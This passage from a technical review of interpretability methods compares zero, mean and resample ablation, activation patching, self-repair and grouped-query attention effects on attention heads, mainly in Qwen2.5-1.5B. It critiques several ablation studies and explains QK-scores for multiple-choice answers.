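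As a control, Huang compared the five heads with the largest effects to random sets of five. Huang selected the top five on half of the 200 copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads from the whole model and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect.

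The five heads may still not be specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, but about 8 per cent of random sets of heads showed at least as large a gap, and 27 per cent did in a larger rerun. Four of the five are in the first two layers and one is in the last, so they do not include heads 5.1 and 5.5, the induction heads that Kissane and colleagues studied in the same model. Ranking heads by how much their removal damages copying may therefore select heads that many later parts of the model depend on, whatever the task.

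### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A head's output on a text $x$ can be split into its average over a set of reference texts and the text's deviation from that average:

$$z_t(x) = \mu_t + \delta_t(x)$$

As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both $\mu_t$ and $\delta_t(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_t(x)$. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text $x'$, which keeps $\mu_t$ but replaces $\delta_t(x)$ with $\delta_t(x')$. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this by processing 25 texts together and giving each one the outputs from its neighbour.

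Here are two invented heads, each tested on two texts. The first adds 5.1 to the right answer's logit difference on one text and 4.9 on the other, while the rest of the model contributes −3 on both. The second head favours "flooded" by 2 on a text where "flooded" is right and "closed" by 2 on a text where "closed" is right, with nothing from the rest of the model. The table gives the logit difference on the two texts:

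| Invented head | Intact | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 2.1, 1.9 | −3, −3 | 2, 2 | 1.9, 2.1 |
| Depends on the text | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

Under zero ablation, the first head looks essential, because the model ranks the wrong answer higher on both texts. Mean ablation shows that the head's output barely depends on the text. The rest of the model relies on the head for a constant, much as it might rely on a bias. For the second head, zero and mean ablation give the same result because its average output is zero. Resampling makes the model give the wrong answer a high probability, because the head's output now carries evidence from the other text.

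*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits the argument against zero ablation to Neel Nanda and illustrates it with a head that always adds 100. In the paper's small model, mean ablation of the first layer's heads doubled the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper still concludes that these heads' outputs depend little on the input.

The problem is relevant to Qwen2.5-1.5B because zero ablation always removes the constant that the value bias $b_V$ adds to a head's output, and mean ablation always keeps it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has no value biases. Performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by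 about 6 per cent. The two methods may agree less often in Qwen2.5-1.5B because of its value biases.

In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, posted on a forum in 2026, zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its average had opposite effects. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream into separate features, on layer 12. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. On 2,000 texts with a repeated token, zeroing head 3 in that layer reduced the feature's activity by 57 per cent, while replacing the head's output with its average raised it by 7 per cent. The experimenter had already drafted an account in which head 3 drives the feature, but dropped it after seeing the increase.

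This is one person's result on one layer of a different model, without resample ablation, and the effect sizes come from a single run. It also doesn't show that the mean result is correct. The average came from the same texts, all of which end with a repeated token. If it was taken at that token, it would still contain anything head 3 adds whenever a token repeats, and the feature could respond as before. An average over texts without repetition would test this. The two methods sometimes agree, as when the experimenter ablated head 6 and another feature fell by about 30 per cent under both.

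The choice of reference texts therefore matters as much as the choice of method. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* computes a separate average for each token position over 20,000 samples. In Saanum and colleagues' sequences, where a new chunk starts every eight tokens, such an average would keep any signal that marks the start of a chunk. An average over ordinary text would remove that signal, but could be quite unlike anything the head produces on random tokens. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It uses zero ablation instead, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by removing them completely.

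The label a paper gives an ablation isn't a reliable guide to the method either. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" to mean making a head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. The head still outputs an average of the value vectors in the current text, so it passes on information that true mean ablation would remove.

### Holding attention patterns fixed

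Ablating a head can change where later heads attend. If a researcher removes the head that attends one token back, the induction heads that rely on it can no longer attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The model then stops predicting repeated tokens, even though the induction heads are intact.

Pattern-preserving ablation separates this from other effects. The researcher runs the model once and saves every head's attention pattern, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads made to reuse their saved patterns. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) kept the other heads' attention fixed in this way in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, to test which heads affect how well a model predicts human reading times. Ordinary ablation, which lets everything downstream change, is then called full ablation.

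A head that attends one token back could appear to have no effect under pattern-preserving ablation, because it helps the model mainly by directing the attention of induction heads. An induction head that passes the successor's identity directly to the prediction should have a similar effect under both methods. A large difference between the results suggests that the head works by changing where other heads attend. Researchers can also measure a later head's attention directly, as Saanum and colleagues did after ablating head 13-4.

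### Activation patching

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head's output. Activation patching can also test whether that output is enough to change the model's behaviour. The researcher inserts a head's output from one text into a run on another, as Feucht and colleagues did to find concept heads. Resample ablation is a form of activation patching that takes the inserted output from a random text. It is more informative to use two texts that differ only in the feature being studied.

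For the text about the banks, the clean version ends "By the river the bank" and the corrupted version ends "On the hill the bank". The right continuation changes from "flooded" to "closed", while the length and the earlier sentences stay the same. Let $D$ be the score of "flooded" minus the score of "closed". Inserting a head's clean output at the last token of the corrupted run restores this fraction of the difference:

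$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 2.0 in the clean run, −1.5 in the corrupted run and −0.8 after patching, the head restores 0.7 of the 3.5 difference, or 20 per cent. A head that always adds the same constant would restore nothing, so patching avoids the main weakness of zero ablation.

Patching can also isolate one route through the model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* replaced the outputs of several first-layer heads with their averages and saved the resulting output of one second-layer head. It then inserted that output into a run where everything else, including the first-layer heads, worked normally. Any change in the prediction therefore had to pass through the second-layer head.

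### Removing every induction head from Qwen2.5-1.5B

In the main ablation on this model, Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all its induction heads to zero and measured accuracy on their second-order and third-order sequences, averaged over 32 sequences. They did the same with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy fell to chance in the 0.5B and 1.5B models, and fell sharply in the 3B model but stayed above chance. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen heads that weren't induction heads, which reduced accuracy slightly at most.

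The comparison rules out the possibility that removing this many heads of any kind would ruin the predictions. It also makes it unlikely that the zeros went in after the output matrix, because the zeroed numbers would then have had little to do with the chosen heads. However, the paper doesn't say whether the random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads. If most induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B lie in layers 14 to 20, as Venkatesh's heatmap suggests, a random sample would have taken only about a quarter of its heads from those layers.

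It is hard to say which way this biases the result. An unmatched sample includes some heads from the first layers, where removing heads did the most damage in Huang's experiment, and some from the last layers, where few later components could depend on them. Matching the layers probably wouldn't eliminate a difference as large as the one Saanum and colleagues found, but it could change the size.

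Other kinds of matching can matter more. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated a head in Gemma 4 31B and found an effect 2.8 times that of control heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times that of heads whose output matrices had a similar norm. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), one set of heads from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images, ranked above all 20 random sets matched by both layer and attention to the image, but not above all 20 sets matched by layer alone.

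Attention sinks make a control of this kind useful for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On random tokens, a head with no pattern to follow may attend mostly to the sink, so removing the head would do little damage, whatever it does on other texts. A stricter control would draw heads that are in the same layers as the induction heads and attend to the sink about as much. It would also need many draws, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.05) with 20 random sets and 1/251 (about 0.004) with 250. A layer where most heads are induction heads may not have enough others to draw from.

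The experiment also doesn't show how specific the damage is, because a model that could no longer process any text would also be at chance on these sequences. Measuring the loss on ordinary text under the same ablation would address this, but Saanum and colleagues don't report this measurement. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the drop comes from removing constants, including $b_V$. Log-probabilities would show whether the model had lost all information about the right answer or only enough to change its first choice.

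### Self-repair

A head can contribute to a prediction even when removing it makes little difference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues (2019) with introducing zero ablation of heads, and reports that most of the 144 heads in BERT mattered little when removed individually. One reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing output.

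McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer caused another to make up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason to learn backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that it also happens when a single head is missing and on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what direct logit attribution measures:

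$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and resample ablation removes that contribution. If nothing else in the model changed, the score would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but the repair was usually incomplete, so removing one still slightly lowered the right token's score. The amount of repair varied a good deal between tokens, and sometimes later parts of the model overcompensated and the score rose. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token wasn't clearly related to the change after ablation, so multiplying a measured drop by a standard correction wouldn't recover the head's contribution.

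Part of the compensation needs no backup component. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the final rescaling makes everything left in it count for more. If the model divides by $S$ before ablation and by $S'$ afterwards, the change in score from this and the lost direct effect is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

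If the right token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51, or −0.31. Normalisation alone offsets almost two fifths of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair, and note that RMSNorm, which Qwen2.5-1.5B uses, works the same way.

The method of ablation affects this too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 for about 91 per cent of tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zeroing a helpful output from another head could raise the right token's score. This problem affects a logit difference less. If the right answer leads a wrong one by 3 points, a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.06 to the lead.

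Other compensation comes from heads that normally lower the prediction's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. Three heads copy that name into the prediction, and later heads lower its score. Removing the three copying heads made the later heads lower the score less, since there was less to suppress. Two of these later heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Their response depends partly on changes in where they attend, which pattern-preserving ablation would prevent.

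If ablating a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B barely changes the score, the head may therefore be idle, later parts of the model may compensate, or another head may already supply the same information. Checking the head's direct effect helps to distinguish these cases. If the direct effect is large, the head was contributing and something made up for its absence. A small direct effect is less conclusive, because a head may contribute only through later layers, as a head that attends to the previous token does.

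### Ablating heads one at a time and together

Removing heads individually can give a very different picture from removing them together. The invented logit differences below start at 3 and end at −1 when both heads are missing, but the heads are related in different ways:

| Relationship between heads A and B | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
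| B compensates when A is missing | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −1 |
| B needs what A writes | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the separate drops add up to 0.5, but removing both heads lowers the difference by 4. In the third row, the separate drops add up to 8 because both include the same loss. Accuracy would not distinguish the first two rows, since the model answers correctly in each until both heads are removed.

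In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-2 Small 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much lower the model's loss was on the copy. Replacing the outputs of the model's five induction heads with their averages removed 60.8 per cent of that advantage. Wang then ablated a group of 30 heads that included those five. Wang identified this group from the model's weights alone, by finding heads whose outputs align with what other heads read. Ablating all 30 removed 94.7 per cent of the advantage, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

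Removing any one of the other 25 heads had almost no effect, but removing them together with the induction heads eliminated another third of the model's copying. Wang concludes that these heads contain redundant machinery that a search for individual heads misses. Redundancy may also explain why the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stayed above chance. That model may have more backup heads, or it may have heads that attend to the right successors but didn't pass the induction test. Saanum and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

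Joint ablation can show that a group of heads matters without showing which members do, so the drop to chance in Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't mean that every induction head is needed. For example, heads 1 and 6 in layer 15 may pass on the same word from two different repetitions of a phrase, so removing only one might have no effect. Ablating them separately and together, on texts where a different word follows each repetition, would show whether they substitute for each other.

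### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The conclusion also depends on how the researcher defines in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any useful examples in the prompt.

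They found function-vector heads by activation patching. They averaged a head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, inserted that average into prompts where the answers had been shuffled among the examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The top 2 per cent of heads on this score rarely overlapped with the top 2 per cent on the induction score, and in seven models the two groups had no heads in common. The two scores were still related, since in most models function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

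Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads. To separate the two types, they repeated the experiment, but when removing heads of one type they spared the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then had about as little effect as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. Some of the earlier loss of accuracy had apparently come from heads that scored highly on both tests. Zero ablation gave similar results.

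The second measure was how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which Olsson and colleagues had used to measure in-context learning. Unlike on the first measure, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. From the first measure alone, a researcher would conclude that induction heads hardly matter for in-context learning, and from the second alone, that they matter more than function-vector heads.

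In Saanum and colleagues' sequences, the model only has to find the right earlier occurrence and copy what followed, without inferring a task from examples. Induction heads should matter most in this situation, and the drop to chance in Qwen2.5-1.5B is strong evidence that they matter there. The result doesn't show that the model would fail to translate a word after seeing ten translated examples. Because Yin and Steinhardt tested no Qwen models, testing that would require a separate ablation that identifies function-vector heads and spares them.

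## What changes when six heads share the same keys and values?

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing a head's output removes only that head, but changing a key or value vector affects all six heads that share it. A researcher who overlooks this can mistake the effect of six heads for the effect of one. This may have happened in Venkatesh's ablation study, which found that a single ablation stopped this model from recalling facts and concluded that grouped-query attention concentrates such abilities in one or two heads.

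### Which parts the heads share

In each layer, heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0 and heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1.

This order depends on how the software copies the vectors. TransformerLens stores two keys and two values per token and expands them to twelve of each just before it computes patterns and head outputs, according to *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*. It uses `repeat_interleave`, which repeats each item in place, giving six 0s followed by six 1s. Repeating the pair instead would give 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which would put all the even-numbered heads in one group. An analysis script with that order would run without an error but match heads to the wrong values. PyTorch's *Added Grouped Query Attention to scaled_dot_product_attention API* describes the same function in its basic attention code and notes that FlashAttention doesn't need the copies.

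Each head still has its own query matrix, query bias, attention pattern and output slice. Yamagiwa and colleagues write a head's QK matrix as $W_Q^\top W_K$ and its OV matrix as $W_O W_V$, so heads in one group have one factor of each matrix in common. All six read an attended token through the same 128 directions when they compute scores, and through another 128 when they gather values. Together, heads 6 to 11 add the following to the residual stream:

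$$\sum_{h=6}^{11} W_O^h z_t^h = \sum_{j \le t}\Big(\sum_{h=6}^{11} A^h_{t,j}\,W_O^h\Big)v_j$$

All six heads share the same value $v_j$, which is multiplied by the sum of their output slices, each weighted by that head's attention to position $j$. If two heads in a group have the same row of attention weights, their outputs are identical, and only their output slices can make the vectors they add differ. Two heads from different groups can have the same row of weights and still gather different information, because their values differ.

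### Removing one head or six

For a text of $T$ tokens, these interventions at every token have the following effects within the layer:

| Set to zero | Shape of the full array | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output of head 6 | $T \times 12 \times 128$ | Removes head 6 |
| Query of head 6 | $T \times 12 \times 128$ | Makes head 6 attend evenly |
| Value vectors of key-value head 1 | $T \times 2 \times 128$ | Removes heads 6 to 11 |
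| Keys of key-value head 1 | $T \times 2 \times 128$ | Makes heads 6 to 11 attend evenly |

Zeroing a query or key makes all the head's attention scores equal, so the head still passes on a plain average of the values. Zeroing the value vector at one token removes what that token contributes to all six heads, at that token and every later one.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) works with head outputs for this reason. The layer adds up one term per query head, so zeroing one head's output removes only that head's term, even when the heads share keys and values. Saanum and colleagues also describe zeroing the outputs of the induction heads, which should have left the other heads in each group working.

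TransformerLens has an option, `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, that gives each query head its own copy of the keys and values (*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py*, 2026). Zeroing entry 0 of the value array removes heads 0 to 5 when the option is off, but only head 0 when it is on. The code's comments call the indexed dimension `head_index` in both cases, so a researcher should check whether its size is 2 or 12.

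### Venkatesh's experiment

Venkatesh wanted to know whether the design of a model's attention matters more than its size for how easily researchers can analyse it. The study compares three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, in which every query head has its own keys and values. It uses three tasks:

- In name identification, the model completes a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". The measure is the score of the right name (Mary) minus the score of the wrong one (John). Venkatesh scored each head on 20 sentences and measured the effect of removing more and more heads on 500.
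- In the induction task, the model predicts B at the end of the 200 random sequences described earlier, and the measure is its loss.
- In factual recall, the model gives the single-token answer to prompts such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh wrote 493 facts from ten areas and kept those that a model knew, which left 299 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A second set contained only facts that all the models in a family knew.

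For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted the ablations needed to cause 80 per cent damage. The last three columns below give these counts. The second column gives the share of a layer's heads that depend on one key-value head:

| Model | Share of a layer | Names | Induction | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1/12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
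| Pythia-1.4B | 1/16 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1/32 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1/4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one ablation in layer 0 lowered the average logit difference between the names from 1.368 to −1.030. On a sentence with these averages, the right name would go from 3.9 times as likely as the wrong one to about a third as likely. Ablating the most important head in Pythia-1.4B lowered the difference by only 0.231, from 0.408. Percentages are a better comparison because the models start from such different levels. The drop was 57 per cent for Pythia-1.4B and 175 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

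An ablation in layer 0 also reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's factual accuracy to 0.017, or about five of its 299 facts. Venkatesh lists this as a drop of 97.2 per cent. If the drop is relative to the original accuracy, the model started at about 0.61.

### Did one ablation remove one head?

Venkatesh presents these results as evidence that a single head carries each ability. But several details suggest that each ablation in the Qwen2.5 models zeroed a shared value vector, which in Qwen2.5-1.5B would have removed half the attention heads in a layer.

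According to the paper's appendix, ablating one key-value head ("value zeroing" in the main text) removes "an entire row of query heads". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that row would be six of the twelve query heads.

The ranking of heads is also consistent with this method. For name identification in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads are 0-6, 0-7, 0-8, 0-9 and 0-10, all of which use key-value head 1. Venkatesh seems to rank heads by score, since the lists for the Pythia models start with the highest-scoring head and aren't in numerical order. Five unrelated scores would put the heads in numerical order by chance only once in 120 times, yet the lists for all three Qwen2.5 models are in that order. If the program removed the same key-value head each time, the scores would be tied, and a sorting function could leave the heads in numerical order. The list for the 7B model runs from 0-1 to 0-5 but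 omits head 0-0, which belongs to the same group, so the ties may not have been exact in that model.

The damage curves also fit this account. On name identification, all three Qwen2.5 models pass 80 per cent damage after the first ablation and stay there, as one would expect if the next few heads on the list had already been removed. Damage could also level off for other reasons, and only checking the ablation code could settle which explanation is right.

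Counting query heads instead of ablations changes the comparison. For name identification, removing two heads cut Pythia-1.4B's logit difference by 80 per cent, while the single ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B may have removed six heads. Name identification could therefore be concentrated in fewer heads in Pythia-1.4B. For induction, the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B would have removed between 6 and 36 heads, depending on how many of the ablations were in the same group. The 22 heads removed from Pythia-1.4B fall within that range.

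The difference in factual recall is harder to explain this way, because 50 heads is still many more than six. However, Venkatesh gave the Pythia models sentences to complete and the Qwen2.5 models questions to answer. The facts also differed, with 84 that every Pythia model could recall and 230 that every Qwen2.5 model could recall. The choice of facts can make a large difference. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the 84 shared facts, but only four on the larger set that it could recall itself.

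A direct test would be to zero the outputs of heads 0-6 to 0-11 one at a time and then all together. If removing 0-6 alone took the logit difference from 1.368 to about −1.030, Venkatesh's conclusion would hold for name identification in this model. If removing each head had a small effect but removing all six had a large one, name identification would depend on several heads in the group. For a fairer comparison with Pythia-1.4B, one could also remove eight of the 16 heads in a single Pythia layer at once.

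Even a clear difference between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families wouldn't show that grouped-query attention caused it. Venkatesh acknowledges that they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and suggests training matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

### Numbers that disagree

Several of the paper's figures don't match. In one table, removing the top head lowers Qwen2.5-1.5B's logit difference by 1.860, but the values before and after ablation in the text above the table differ by 2.398. The smaller figure may come from the 20 sentences used to score heads and the larger one from the full 500.

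The text also gives Qwen2.5-0.5B's count for factual recall as both one and eight, while the table lists one. Venkatesh concludes that circuits in grouped-query models concentrate in "one or two heads" across all three tasks, but induction took six ablations in both larger Qwen2.5 models.

The accuracy of 0.017 is the hardest to interpret because the table lists it as the result of ablating every head in layer 0, while the text attributes it to key-value head 1 alone. If both are right, removing heads 0 to 5 as well did not lower accuracy further. If the table is right and the text is wrong, the result doesn't show that ablating either group of six heads alone is enough to disrupt recall.

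### Is the damage in layer 0 specific?

Layer 0 comes first, so its heads can use only the identity and position of each token. Every later layer builds on what they add. Removing half of them might therefore impair performance on almost any task, in which case the result would reveal little about how the model identifies names or recalls facts.

The paper's results give some reason to suspect this. Head 0-6 ranks first for both name identification and factual recall, which have little in common. The controls don't rule it out, because they come from other layers. Ablating a random head in a middle layer didn't harm name identification, and ablations in any other layer improved factual accuracy. These controls show that the method doesn't always cause damage, but not that the damage in layer 0 is specific to either task.

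The negative logit difference suggests that the model has not broken down completely. If it could no longer distinguish the names, the average difference should be near zero. Instead it is −1.030, which means the wrong name gets the higher logit on average, so some information about the sentence must survive. The damaged model may be repeating the wrong name because it occurs twice in the example and closer to the end.

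Damage in the first layer can also come from a few particular heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied a 51-million-parameter model trained to repeat a code word from earlier in a text. In one training run, removing four of the first layer's 16 heads lowered accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. Those first four heads therefore matter for the task, but the comparison doesn't show whether removing them would also harm the model on other text.

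Xu's control uses the same number of heads from the same layer, none of them among the heads being tested. In a layer of twelve, the only such control for heads 6 to 11 is heads 0 to 5, so the natural control for one key-value head is the other one. A single comparison can't show how unusual a result is. Zeroing head outputs allows more comparisons, because there are 924 ways to choose six heads from twelve, though all but one of these sets overlap with heads 6 to 11.

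A random control isn't enough to establish that damage is specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Removing them usually did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing the components for another task did nearly as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of choosing components and 5.4 under another. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were feed-forward layers, so the result may not apply to attention heads alone.

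Comparing damage across tasks addresses this more directly. Kadir and colleagues subtract the average damage on three control tasks from the damage on the task of interest:

$$\text{selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \tfrac{1}{3}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. The target task is to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. The three controls are a question about the record's category, a question about what "IP" stands for, and an arithmetic question without the record. If ablating a head lowered the log-probability by 2.0 on the target and by 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5 on the controls, its selectivity would be only 0.2, despite the large effect on the target.

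For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most useful controls would be ordinary text and the induction sequences. Venkatesh does not report the loss on ordinary text. The induction result may not help either, because the heads' scores on that task come from their attention to B. The highest scores are in layers 14 to 20, so the six ablations may not have included layer 0. If removing heads 0-6 to 0-11 greatly increased the loss on both kinds of text, the simplest explanation would be that much of the model depends on them.

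### Why heads 1 and 4 in layer 15 differ

Shared keys also narrow down the possible reasons why heads in one group follow different strategies. In Saanum and Schulz's maps of layer 15, head 1 attends mostly to the previous repetition of a phrase, while head 4 attends to all earlier repetitions about equally. Both heads use key-value head 0, and so share the same keys, whether the maps number heads from zero or one.

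Consider how a head divides its attention between two earlier tokens, $i$ and $j$. The other tokens cancel out of the ratio of the weights, which leaves

$$\log\frac{A_{t,i}}{A_{t,j}} = \frac{(R_t q_t)\cdot(R_i k_i - R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{128}}$$

The term in the second pair of brackets is the same for heads 1 and 4, so any difference in this ratio must come from their queries. Both heads compute their queries from the same rescaled residual stream, so their queries can differ only through their query matrices and biases, which have 196,736 parameters per head.

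A small example shows that different queries are enough to produce both patterns from the same keys. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the rotated keys of the first, middle and latest successors are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). A head with the rotated query (2, 0) gives these successors weights of 0.05, 0.19 and 0.77, much like head 1. A head with the rotated query (1, 1) gives each a third, much like head 4.

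Heads 1 and 4 share the same keys, so head 4's sensitivity to context can't come from information that head 1's keys lack. When Saanum and Schulz shuffled one repetition of the phrase, head 4 gave it almost no weight, so the shared keys must differ in some way between the shuffled and intact copies. Head 1's query may respond more strongly to something else, such as distance.

Sharing also complicates experiments on the keys. If a researcher changes a key to test what head 4 responds to, the other five heads in its group may attend differently too, and any change in the prediction could come from them. The researcher can avoid this by giving each head its own copy of the keys and changing only head 4's copy, or by changing only head 4's attention scores.

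The same reasoning may not apply to heads 6 and 7 in Saanum and Schulz's maps. If the numbering starts at zero, both use key-value head 1. If it starts at one, they are heads 5 and 6 counting from zero and use different key-value heads, so their patterns could differ because of their keys, their queries or both.

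## What do a head's query, key and output vectors add to its attention pattern?

An attention weight depends on how well the query matches the key, the distance between the two tokens, and the scores of the other tokens. By recording the query and key vectors, researchers can study the match on its own. The output vector can show which words the head directly makes more or less likely, information the attention pattern doesn't contain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, researchers have examined queries and keys while the model answered multiple-choice questions, and head outputs while it repeated a single word.

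### The QK-score

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call select-and-copy heads, which pick out the right option in a multiple-choice question and pass its content on. Each prompt lists four possible answers, A to D, followed by "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model should continue with a letter.

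By the end of an option's line, the model has read the whole option, so the vectors at the end-of-line token can contain its meaning. The QK-score of option $i$ is the product of the query at the last token, $N$, and the key at that option's end-of-line token, $e_i$:

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{e_i}$$

The query and key vectors are taken before the rotary encoding is applied. The option with the highest score counts as the head's choice. The full stop after an option's text also worked well in place of the end-of-line token. The option's letter was almost useless unless the prompt contained solved examples.

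The head's attention weights rank the options by the same product after rotation. Dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ and applying the softmax don't change the order, and an attention sink reduces the weights of all the options by the same factor. The QK-score and the attention weights can therefore rank different options first only because of the rotation.

A small example shows how that can happen. The fastest of the 64 pairs of coordinates turns by one radian per token. Suppose the query has (1, 0) in this pair and zeros elsewhere:

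| Option | Tokens before the last one | Key in this pair | Product before rotation | Product after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1.10 |
| B | 16 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.96 |
| C | 11 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.00 |
| D | 6 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.96 |

Option A matches the query best, but its distance from the last token gives it the lowest score of the four, and the head attends most to D. Distance would have little effect in a pair that rotates more slowly. Half of the 64 pairs turn by a tenth of a radian or less over 100 tokens, so a head that compares content mainly in those pairs would rank the options almost the same with and without rotation.

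Leaving out the rotation also stops the key bias $b_K$ from favouring options at particular distances. The query bias $b_Q$ still affects the options' relative scores, because $b_Q \cdot k_{e_i}$ differs between them.

Position can still affect the QK-score indirectly, because an earlier layer may have recorded in the residual stream which option comes first. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that QK-scores sometimes favour particular letters, and that this partly matches the model's own bias.

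The rotation may also matter less in practice than the example suggests. For Llama-3.1-8B without solved examples, the best head's QK-score was right on 63.4 per cent of the exam questions in MMLU, and the best head's attention weights were right on 62.7 per cent. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the figures were 84.0 and 84.2 per cent. The gap was larger on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a text, with 63.4 per cent for the QK-score and 59.5 per cent for the attention weights.

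### One head against the whole model

For each set of questions, Tulchinskii and colleagues ranked all 336 heads on 500 questions and tested the best one on others. Testing on separate questions matters because, with so many heads to choose from, the best head's lead on the first 500 is probably partly due to luck. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three prompts with explicit instructions. In HaluDialogue, the correct answer is the most suitable reply in a conversation.

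| Questions | Model's own answers | QK-score of one head |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| CosmosQA | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| HellaSwag | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| HaluDialogue | 35.9 | 38.3 |

Random guessing among six options would be right about 17 per cent of the time. A single head's query and keys therefore contain nearly enough information to match the model's accuracy. These vectors depend on what earlier layers have computed, so the head doesn't compute the answers alone.

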